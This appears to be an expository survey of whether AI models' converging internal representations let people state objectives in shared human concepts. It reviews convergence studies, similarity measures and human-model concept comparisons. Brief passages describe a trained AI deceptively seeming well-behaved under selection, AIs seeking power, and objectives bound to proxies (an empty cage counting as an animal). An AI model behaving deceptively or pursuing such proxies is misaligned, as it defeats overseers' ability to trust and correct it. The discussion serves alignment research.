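# Whether similar internal representations let us specify AI objectives in shared concepts

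## The argument from similar representations to shared objectives

Representational convergence is the tendency of different AI systems to represent the same inputs more similarly as the systems become more capable. Researchers have looked for it mainly in neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting internal weights. It matters to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because any instruction to an AI has to use concepts, and the AI may not have the concepts its instructors have in mind. If capable systems and humans all arrive at much the same concepts, people could perhaps state an objective in terms that an AI would understand as they do. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from the Swiss technical university EPFL, says that the idea of convergence led some people to hope that advanced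 AI systems would become easier to align.

### The basic terms

When a vision network receives a photograph of an oak, thousands of its internal units take on numerical values. This list of numbers is the network's representation of the photograph, and we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The point for the oak photograph is near the point for a photograph of a birch and far from the point for one of a lorry. Two networks have similar representations when inputs that are close together in one network's space are also close together in the other's, even if the numbers themselves have nothing in common.

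A concept is what a system uses to sort cases into those that fall under a term and those that do not. Its extension is the set of all the cases it covers, including possible ones, so the extension of "tree" includes every existing oak and every oak that could ever grow. Hardly anyone has decided what a concept covers in every case. Edge cases are those that differ from the concept's familiar examples, such as a banana plant, which looks like a tree but is classed by botanists as a herb, or a steel phone mast covered in plastic needles, which isn't a tree but can pass for a pine from a motorway. Two parties can agree about every tree either has encountered and still disagree about edge cases.

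An objective is the rule by which an AI system ranks outcomes. For example, the ranking produced by the objective "Prefer the outcome in which this valley has more trees" depends on the AI's concept of a tree. If that concept includes phone masts disguised as trees, a valley full of masts will rank high. This outcome is a false positive because it fits the AI's concept but not the intended human concept. In machine-learning papers, a "training objective" is something different. It is the numerical score that training pushes a network to improve, and a network has one whether or not the finished system pursues anything.

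### The five premises

To get from similar representations to an objective that people can trust, one needs five premises.

1. Convergence: capable models come to represent the same inputs alike.
2. Human match: they also come to represent those inputs as humans do.
3. Content: systems whose representations are alike have the same concepts.
4. Binding: people can find the shared concept in the AI and make it the term of the AI's objective.
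5. Optimization: the objective still ranks outcomes as its author intended when the AI searches hard for the best one.

Any of these claims can hold while the next one fails. Suppose that every capable network had learned about woodland from infrared satellite images. The networks might agree closely on a way of grouping plants by water content that no one walking in a forest would recognise. They would then have converged without matching human representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, grant that two models cannot converge on the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. They also point out that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A match produced this way would depend on the researchers'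 habits and might disappear if those habits changed.

A match with human representations does not guarantee shared content either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Some internal state becomes active when a dog appears, and also when a horse appears in poor light. The state could be a representation of dogs that occasionally misfires, or an accurate representation of dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Both descriptions fit the same correlations, so we cannot use the correlations to choose between them. Comparing the state with a similar one in a second system does not help, because the same question arises there. The choice matters for an objective because the horse is a mistake that better lighting would remove under the first description, but a valid instance of what the AI has to bring about under the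 second.

Even if the AI has exactly our concept of a tree, engineers may be unable to locate it among billions of weights. This is one form of the ontology identification problem, which is how to tie an objective to the intended things in a world-model whose categories nobody knew in advance. Training may also attach the objective to something that merely accompanies trees, such as the tree count in a forester's monthly report. In both cases, binding the objective to the concept fails even though the AI has the right concept.

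The gap between binding and optimization is narrower, and it depends on how literally one takes "the same concept". If the human and AI concepts agreed on every possible case, the remaining danger would lie in what the objective leaves out. For example, maximizing the number of trees in a valley might leave no room for its village. But no finite set of comparisons can establish agreement on every possible case. People can check only the cases they think to compare, and an AI that searches hard for the highest-ranking outcome may well choose one that nobody compared.

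### What the convergence literature claims

Huh and colleagues assert that networks are converging, and conjecture that they are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They also offer some evidence of a match with humans, citing work in which the internal activity of networks resembles that of brains. They suggest this is because brains and machines face the same problem of extracting structure from images, text and sounds.

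Huh and colleagues draw several implications, all of which concern what models represent and how accurately, rather than objectives in the sense used here. One is that scale is sufficient for convergence, though some methods reach it more efficiently than others. Another is that images should help to train language models and sentences should help to train vision models. They also expect translation between kinds of data to become easier and larger models to amplify bias less, and they think hallucination (the confident output of false statements) may decline as models grow. The implication about bias comes closest to the subject of values, but they add that the biases would not disappear and would instead reflect those of the data more accurately. Someone who cites the paper in support of shared objectives has to supply the content, binding and optimization premises from elsewhere.

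Even the first premise is disputed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) re-examined the evidence for convergence. Gröger told EPFL that models may still differ significantly in how they represent the world globally, and he thinks this matters for alignment.

### Wentworth's conditional argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth did extend the argument to binding. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he asked whether ordinary deep learning might produce an AI that pursues human values without a breakthrough in safety. He answered with a chain of conditions and assigned a probability to each.

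The argument starts from the problem that a model can predict as well as anyone could want and still not let its users specify what they care about. For example, a computer model could simulate every molecule in a forest. It would contain all the information about the trees, but nothing in it would mark which molecules belong to a tree. To use "tree" as a target, users also need a specification of where the trees are in the model, which Wentworth calls the embedding. Similarly, a molecular simulation of humans would contain human values without marking where they are.

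Real networks cannot afford to track molecules, and Wentworth thinks this is lucky. They have to summarise, and in networks that had learned only to predict, researchers found "tree" in a simple form, sometimes as the activity of a single unit. He explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of each cell in a trunk makes no difference to anything at a distance, because noise drowns the signal; the presence of the tree does make a difference. In a later talk Wentworth put the general claim, the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, in a sentence: most human concepts work this way, and a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones. That amounts to convergence, human match and content all at once, for most concepts if not for every one. (The theory of natural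 latents is an attempt to state mathematically when such a shared summary exists.)

It is less clear whether the claim extends to values. Wentworth argues by analogy that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of humans should include their values. He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values, and said that much of his doubt was about whether natural abstraction was the right way to think about the matter. The analogy seems to be the weakest part of the argument, because people argue about what they value and change their minds afterward, so their values are not simply there to measure as a tree's branches are.

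The next step is binding, in which developers take a network that already has the concept and train it further on human judgements. These judgements are only a proxy for the concept. Volunteers labelling photographs, for example, will click "tree" when a photograph looks like a tree to them, so "contains a tree" and "looks like a tree to a volunteer" both fit their labels. The second rule fits better because it also predicts the volunteers' mistakes, but the network already has the first and can use it easily. If the labels are noisy enough, training may never gain anything by switching to the second rule, and the system will keep using the real concept as a proxy for the flawed data. Wentworth hopes the same will happen with human values. The data must be good enough to pick out those values but too poor to reveal the process that generated the data, and he concedes that this window "may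 not even exist".

*Alignment By Default* gives this step a 10–20% chance, assuming the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, consistent with its overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. Its suggested long-term estimate is half that. It describes the most likely failure as deception, though not necessarily a deliberate plot. If developers try many training schemes and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they select for seeming to behave well, and nothing in the scheme would detect the difference. Even if the path worked, nobody would know for sure that it had. *Alignment By Default* presents the outcome in its title as improbable but worth taking seriously, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a prediction that convergence solves alignment.

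### The sceptic's two doubts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about advanced AI, rejects more of the argument's steps. In 2022 he wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth attributed most of their disagreement to this claim and put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it at 10–20%.

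Yudkowsky's reply beneath the post was milder and more useful than the slogan. He wrote that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected more divergence in concepts that concern possible actions, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand": a system that never experiences effort might have no such category, or might have several where humans have one. He considers human values heavily reflective. His doubt about human match and content therefore barely affects concepts like trees and applies mainly to the concepts an objective would most need.

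His other doubt was about binding, that is, whether machine learning could reliably point an AI at any goal its builders chose, even given a fairly compact translation from human concepts into the AI's. He guessed that more of the disagreement was about this. Wentworth answered that he did not expect such training to manage it either, and that his hopes rested on other techniques. So the best-known optimist about shared concepts and one of the best-known pessimists both doubt that an AI that has a concept can be reliably made to pursue it, at least through ordinary training.

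### Having a concept and pursuing it

People can understand a goal without sharing it. A chess player has to understand what the opponent is trying to do, often in detail, in order to prevent it. Similarly, an AI that predicts human behaviour well will probably need some model of what humans want, but we can infer little from that model about what the AI itself will try to bring about. So finding that a network represents honesty as people do gives us evidence about what it knows, but little about whether it will try to be honest.

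Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts this distinction but thinks that knowledge has some bearing on motive. His essay is in part a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives. They compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured reproductive fitness but produced humans who care about other things. Carlsmith replies that selection could not have aimed human motives at inclusive genetic fitness, because until quite recently no human had the concept. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and pick up concepts like honesty and helpfulness early, before developers shape their conduct. A concept available that early is more likely to structure the system's motives. This seems right, but we don't know how much it raises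 the probability of binding, and Carlsmith himself thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look alien if we understood them properly.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People who appeal to convergence may be arguing for any of three conclusions. The most modest is that convergence is evidence for shared concepts, which holds if similar representations are more likely when two systems share concepts than when they don't. Landau and Keren's position is compatible with this conclusion, since they deny only that similarity alone determines what a representation is about. The strength of the evidence depends on the other possible explanations for the similarity, such as the networks having learned from much the same photographs and web pages.

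A stronger conclusion is that convergence makes objectives easier to specify. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives the clearest reason to believe this. If a human concept can only be translated into the AI's internal language at great length, developers would need very high precision to instil it, and a small error would instil a different concept. A short translation leaves fewer places for error. Wentworth claims only that the task becomes easier. Where human concepts do translate, he writes, the technical approaches to alignment are "back on the table", though developers would still have to make one of them work.

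The strongest conclusion is that an objective written in shared terms is safe for a powerful AI to pursue. It depends on all five premises, and the last must hold under the hardest conditions. Carlsmith, though relatively optimistic about human-like concepts, grants for the sake of argument that if an AI's long-term values are not exactly right and it optimizes for them extremely hard, the world will end up roughly valueless by human standards. He aims instead for AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, a goal he thinks can tolerate much more error in the concepts behind it.

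## What similarity measures show about convergence

Researchers test the convergence premise by running two models on the same inputs and measuring how similar their internal representations are. The common measures can give different results for the same pair of models, because each is sensitive to different features of a representation.

### Three similarity measures

Similarity measures compare how two models represent the same $n$ inputs. The first model's representations form the rows of a matrix $X$ and the second model's form the rows of $Y$, with row $i$ of each matrix corresponding to the same input. If one model takes pictures and the other takes text, researchers count each picture and its caption as one input. The measures compare relations among the rows rather than comparing columns directly, because columns correspond to units, and the two networks have different units and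 often different numbers of them.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, starts from how dissimilar each pair of inputs is within each model. That gives two lists, $D_X$ and $D_Y$, with one entry for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. RSA is the Spearman rank correlation between the lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S(D_X,\,D_Y)$$

The score equals 1 when both models rank all the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike. Rotating or enlarging a representation does not change the score, and neither does stretching it unevenly, as long as the pairs stay in the same order.

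Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also depends on the sizes of the similarities. In its linear version, one subtracts each column's mean to get $X_c$ and $Y_c$, and then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c\rVert_F\;\lVert Y_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotation and uniform enlargement leave CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction more than the others does not. The directions along which the inputs vary most dominate the result, so small-scale differences count for little.

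Mutual k-nearest neighbours uses only lists of neighbours. Let $A_i$ be the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first model, and $B_i$ the $k$ closest in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert A_i\cap B_i\rvert$$

It does not depend on how close the neighbours are, on their order within the list, or on how the model arranges everything farther away.

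A toy example shows how similarity measures can disagree. Two models each represent four photographs as points on a line, at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 in the first model and 0, 1, 3 and 1,000 in the second. The six distances between photographs have the same order in both models, and every photograph has the same nearest neighbour, so RSA and mutual neighbours (with $k=1$) both give a perfect score of 1. Linear CKA gives 0.84 because the last photograph is much farther from the rest in the second model.

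The mutual-neighbour score can also fall while CKA and RSA stay high. Suppose one model places 1,000 photographs in ten compact, widely separated groups of 100, and a second model shuffles the positions inside each group. CKA and RSA hardly change, because the groups stay where they were. But with $k=10$, each photograph keeps only about one of its ten nearest neighbours, so the mutual-neighbour score falls to about 0.1.

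### The Platonic hypothesis and its evidence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis largely from measurements of mutual nearest neighbours. Among the 78 vision models they compared, those that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Agreement was higher for CLIP, a family of vision models that learn from captions as well as pictures, but it dropped after CLIP models were trained further on image classification.

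"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for a model that has to perform many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also give a proof for an idealized world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each kind of data records every event without loss, so that different events always produce different records. A network learns to tell records that occur close together in time from records paired at random. If $f(a)$ is its representation of record $a$, the best such network satisfies

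$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two records occur near each other. The fraction is large when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Lossless recording preserves these probabilities, so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text end up with the same inner products. They would have identical metric geometry, up to the constant.

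Huh and colleagues state that their proof covers only lossless records, and real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. They expect the amount of information two signals share to limit how closely the signals' representations can align, and in their tests, more detailed captions raised the alignment scores.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that different kinds of data yield a shared structure but rejects the Platonic reading of it. It argues that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. This looks like a dispute about wording, since Huh and colleagues say at one point that they mean a representation of the distribution, and it does not change the measured trend.

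The level of agreement is a bigger worry than the wording. The best language-vision score was about 0.16. Chance would give 0.01, and identical neighbour lists would give 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

### Why larger models can look more alike

Raw similarity scores are hard to compare across models of different sizes. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues trace this to two effects that make large models look more similar than they are.

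One is width, the number of units in a layer. If two representations are entirely unrelated, one might expect CKA to be near zero. It isn't when the layers are wide compared with the number of inputs. For independent, standardized data with $d_X$ and $d_Y$ columns, the expected squared size of the cross-covariance matrix (the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant factor) is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_X\,d_Y}{n-1}$$

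After normalization, this leaves a baseline for CKA that is roughly proportional to $d/n$. The problem remains when the representations share a signal. Gröger and colleagues proved that, in a simple model of this case, measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the true similarity is. The baseline for mutual neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on width and is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

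The other reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance. Deeper models give more pairs, so their best scores rise even if their representations are no more similar.

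The proposed remedy is a permutation test. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, recompute the score, and repeat a few hundred times. This shows what the measure yields when there is no relationship to find. If $c$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14, while a perfect score remains 1. Correcting for depth requires applying the same shuffle to every layer and repeating the search for the best pair after each shuffle.

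Gröger and colleagues then repeated the language-vision experiment with 1,024 picture-caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Raw correlation with capability | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
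| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA has a built-in correction for small samples. Because it already corrects for width, its raw trend presumably came mostly from the search over layers. Procrustes measures how well one representation fits the other after the best possible rotation. Its figures come from a subset of 48 model pairs.

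Calibration removed much of the growth in CKA with capability, but all 204 model pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and mutual neighbours. It also did not weaken the main evidence from 2024, which rested on mutual neighbours. Gröger and colleagues then used a form of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between very close inputs, and after calibration they found no significant alignment for most model pairs. The 2024 evidence therefore supports the claim that models increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, but not that they increasingly agree about how close those neighbours are.

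The surviving claim, called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis and follows from it, because two models with the same full geometry would also have the same neighbours. In the simulations with unrelated data, RSA's baseline stayed near zero at every width, so the objection about width does not apply to RSA, though the objection about searching over layers does.

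Landau and Keren suggest, citing this work, that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. That seems fair for CKA's growth with scale, but it goes too far for mutual neighbours if "spurious" means accidental, because the permutation test accounts for such accidents. However, the test can't distinguish models that have each learned something about the world from models that have learned the same habits of description from the same web pages.

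### Relations against distances

Mutual neighbours is a local measure that uses only relational structure (which inputs are linked to which), while CKA is a global measure that uses metric geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing the two changes both the scale and the kind of structure being measured. The contrast that Gröger and colleagues attributed to scale might instead reflect the difference between relations and distances.

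To separate the two, they set up a two-by-two design with local and global measures of relational structure, and local and global measures that also require distances to agree. They needed a new measure for global relational structure. Start with the $n$ inputs unconnected and add links in order of length, shortest first, skipping any link between inputs that earlier links already connect. The process ends with $n-1$ links that join all the inputs, known as a minimum spanning tree. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the sets of links in the two models' trees, the score is the share they have in common:

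$$S_{\mathrm{tree}}(X,Y)=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

The lengths of the links do not enter the score.

They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia items, with the same kind of calibration. Tree overlap was above chance for every pair and generally rose with capability, as the mutual-neighbour score did. The two scores were closely related across the pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

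You and colleagues then added distances. Each shared link counted in full only if the two models gave it the same length, after each model's distances had a common scale. Otherwise it received the weight

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j)-\log \tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tilde D$ is the scaled distance and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps a weight of 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $\tau=0.01$. On average, the local score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these three settings. The global score kept 83%, 35% and 5%.

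These figures seem less damaging to metric convergence than the paper's summary suggests. A score that keeps 39% at $\tau=0.1$ is about what one would get if the models' distances between shared neighbours typically differed by a tenth. That would be good agreement for many purposes, though it applies only to the neighbours they share.

The stronger evidence is that the trend weakened when the score took distances into account. Without distances, the average rank correlation between a language model's capability and the local score was 0.91. It fell to 0.74 at $\tau=1$, to 0.38 at $\tau=0.1$ and to 0.29 at the strictest setting, $\tau=0.0001$. The global correlations fell from 0.77 to 0.13. At the strictest settings only near-coincidences count, so noise alone could flatten a trend, but noise is a less likely explanation for the large drop by $\tau=0.1$. The scores fell in much the same way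 when You and colleagues replaced distance with cosine similarity, used a curved-space estimate of distance, or compared video with text.

Both papers find that inputs that are neighbours in one model are increasingly neighbours in others, but that exact distances converge much less. Gröger and colleagues think the evidence supports convergence only within neighbourhoods, while You and colleagues think relational structure also converges globally.

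The spanning tree is a weak basis for that last claim. Barring ties, the tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour, so these links make up at least half of it. In the earlier example of ten separated groups of 100 photographs, the tree has 990 links inside the groups and nine between them. If a second model rearranged the groups completely but left the inside of each unchanged, the overlap would still be at least 0.99. The very high correlation with mutual neighbours may therefore mean that the two measures detect much the same thing. You and colleagues say that the tree does not capture the full global geometry and that other global structures may behave differently. Their criticism of the earlier comparison is sound, but they haven't shown that models agree on the large-scale layout of the world.

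### How fine the agreement is

Both papers relied on about a thousand Wikipedia items, which may matter more than anything they disagree about. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items make up about 1% of the collection, which is not a small neighbourhood. With so few items, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the collection is larger.

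One study kept the original items as queries and enlarged the collection in which the models looked for neighbours. With ten neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. The larger collection contained closer matches for both models, but these were different items. For a given car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so collection size alone can't explain the drop. When the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language held steady.

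Two models could score 0.16 by agreeing only on broad categories. If they sorted 1,024 items into the same sixteen equal groups but agreed about nothing inside the groups, each item would have 63 possible neighbours in its group, and two random choices of ten from those 63 would overlap by about 16% on average. Real models may agree in a less tidy way, but we can't tell from the score alone.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement that survived calibration was actually coarse. The spanning trees came from an equally small collection, so the same doubt applies to them.

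Their second experiment compared vision and language models on a standard set of labelled photographs with detailed captions, using the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. Vision and language reached 83–92% of the ceiling on CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest patterns, but only 51–58% on RSA over the whole collection. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words, so missing description does not fully explain the gap. But when they applied RSA separately within each category, agreement rose to 77–85% of the ceiling. This suggests that agreement does not simply fade at finer detail, and that the models share some fine structure as well, though less than models of the same kind share with each other.

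Researchers also disagree about whether language models' alignment with vision models keeps increasing with capability. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models and found that recent ones did not follow the trend seen in earlier models. Alignment appeared to level off when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, and the trend continued only partially when they used older measures closer to text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trend persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. Poor captions could well hide an improvement in the language model, so the levelling off may partly reflect the data. But Herbst and colleagues also find that agreement between vision and language models remains far below agreement between models of the same kind.

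These results support the convergence premise to different degrees, depending on which models are compared. Models of the same kind often have closely matching representations, even of fine distinctions. Models that learn from different kinds of data share broad categories and some of the structure within them. Researchers have not settled whether this similarity is still growing among the most capable models.

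### What an average leaves out

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) argues that statistical measures of this kind do not show where representations fail to align. Anyone using shared concepts needs to know where those failures are, and even a very high score would not show them.

Suppose two models represent the same 1,000 items, and we list ten neighbours for each item, making 10,000 places in each model. The models agree perfectly except on ten items, which the second model puts among entirely different neighbours. Those ten items' own lists no longer overlap, so 100 matches are lost. The ten items also appeared on about 100 other lists in the first model, and their absence from those lists in the second removes about 100 more matches. In the second model they appear on about 100 new lists, each time replacing a neighbour on which the models would otherwise have agreed. The total loss is about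 300 matches out of 10,000, so the score is still about 0.97.

The models have nothing in common in how they place those ten items, despite their 97% overall agreement. RSA is not much better at revealing this, because only about 2% of all pairs include any of the ten. Calibration does not help either, because it corrects for chance agreement and the agreement on the other 990 items is real.

The loss may not matter much if the ten items are random oddities, but it matters a great deal if they are the edge cases of the concept someone wants to use. For example, whether an AI correctly follows a forester's instruction to plant trees could depend on how it classes a phone mast disguised as a pine, yet the mast is only one of the thousand items scored.

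The mutual-neighbour score is an average of separate scores for each item, so researchers could use their existing data to publish the lowest scores and examine those items. This would reveal the ten misplaced items. It would not reveal disagreements about things missing from the collection, and a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia are unlikely to include many disguised phone masts.

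## How closely model concepts match human concepts

The measurements so far compared models with one another, so they don't test whether models' concepts match people's. To compare people with models, researchers usually ask both the same questions about which things are alike and compare the answers, because they can't read a person's representations as lists of numbers, as they can a network's.

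### The odd-one-out task

A participant in the odd-one-out task sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object gives context for comparing the first two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an early paper on the main dataset of this kind, gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because wine has more in common with milk.

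The dataset covers 1,854 everyday objects from a collection called THINGS. They form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, too many to ask people about them all. The larger version in current use has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, or 0.44% of the possible triplets, and a statistical model predicts the rest.

The model gives each object $i$ a list of weights $x_i$, one for each of several dozen dimensions. The similarity of two objects is $S_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$, which is high when both have large weights on the same dimensions. The probability that a participant pairs $i$ with $j$, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

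$$P(\{i,j\}\mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

In an illustrative example with two dimensions, food and drink, the tomato has weights of (2, 0), the milk (1.5, 1), the wine (1, 2) and the table (0, 0). The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 3. If the third object is the table, the other two similarities are 0, and the model predicts that 91% of people will pair the tomato with the milk. With the wine as the third object, the prediction falls to 33%, because the milk and the wine have a similarity of 3.5.

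Fitting starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the observed answers as probable as possible. Weights cannot be negative, so dimensions never cancel each other out. The procedure also pushes most weights to zero, so that a few dimensions describe each object. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the largest weights on it. One is about food, for example, and another is about the colour red. The same procedure applied to a model's answers yields a second set of dimensions to compare with the human set.

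People often disagree about which of three items is the odd one out, so even the best possible prediction would match an individual's answer only about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third by chance. Researchers call this upper limit the noise ceiling.

### Language models and everyday objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two commercial models the 4.7 million questions. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Each model's answers yielded 66 dimensions for comparison with 66 human ones.

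Both models grouped objects into categories almost as people do. The test assigned each of 1,112 objects from 18 categories to the category with the nearest average position in the concept space. This gave the right category for 87% of objects in the human space, 83% in ChatGPT's and 78% in Gemini's, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The dimensions matched less well. Only 31 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Du and colleagues consider this substantial alignment, but 0.4 is a low threshold, since two dimensions correlated at that level share only 16% of their variance.

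People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models lacked. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock and frozen treats, which people seem to treat as parts of broader groups. Gemini had one dimension for insects that combined the human dimensions for animals and for disgusting things. Part of the difference comes from the experiment, because ChatGPT received short definitions instead of photographs, and a definition of a strawberry may not mention that it is red. But Gemini received the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black.

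Xu, Peng and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a related gap when they compared models with people on about 4,442 words. Models trained only on language came close to people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but did worse on sensory features and worst on movement features. This is a mixed result for specifying objectives, because honesty and fairness don't depend much on colour or movement, but comfort and effort seem to depend heavily on having a body. Yudkowsky's example of a concept an AI might lack, "easy to understand", was also about effort.

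These comparisons use models' answers, which can differ from their internal representations. Du and colleagues checked this with Qwen2-VL, an open model whose internal activity they could inspect. The object similarities implied by its answers correlated at 0.70 with human ones, while those in its internal activity correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a language model, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. So a model that answers like a person may still have much less humanlike representations.

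The form of the question can also affect how closely a model's concepts appear to match human ones. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) derived object similarities from a language model in three ways and compared each with three human measures. Similarities based on feature lists explained 78–89% of the variance in the human measures, those based on odd-one-out answers explained 69–82%, and those based on the model's direct ratings of object pairs explained only 14–51%. Newer models may be more consistent, but a study that uses only one kind of question could easily give a misleading impression of a model's concepts.

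### What a vision network shares with people

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) applied the odd-one-out method to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For any three photographs, the two that produced the most similar internal activity counted as the pair, and the third was the odd one out. Twenty million such choices, covering 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, yielded 70 dimensions.

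VGG-16's object similarities correlated at 0.55 with the human ones. The network relied more on appearance than people do, with many dimensions for properties such as roundness or greenness, while the human dimensions mostly concerned what things are. The language models in Du and colleagues' study relied more on meaning than people do. Two models could therefore be equally similar to people but very different from each other.

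Mahner and colleagues found that a network's dimensions could seem to match human concepts and still differ from them. Heatmaps showed that several dimensions responded to the relevant parts of an image, and images generated to maximize a dimension had the property that people had named it after. The researchers then searched for photographs that scored high on the human version of a dimension and low on the network's, or the reverse. They found that the network's "animal" dimension gave some animals very low scores and responded strongly to cages and mesh, possibly because animals in photographs are often behind wire. If an AI's objective used this dimension to identify animals, an empty cage could satisfy it.

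VGG-16 dates from 2014 and is weak by current standards, but Mahner and colleagues also found a bias towards appearance in other networks, including CLIP, where it was smaller. Language may help reduce this bias. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared vision networks with the same architecture, training images and random starting values. Those that learned from a language model's representations matched human similarity judgments more closely than those that learned category labels. This suggests that how closely a vision model matches people depends partly on how much human description goes into its training.

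### Broad, fine and boundary judgments

A model may agree with people about some kinds of distinction and not others. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected people's odd-one-out judgments on three kinds of question. Coarse questions involve three broadly different things, fine questions involve subtle differences within one category, and class-boundary questions test whether a model can tell one category from another. The researchers tested models on these questions before and after training them to be more human-like. The table gives the share of model answers that matched the majority human answer.

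| Kind of question | Original models | After the extra training | Human noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

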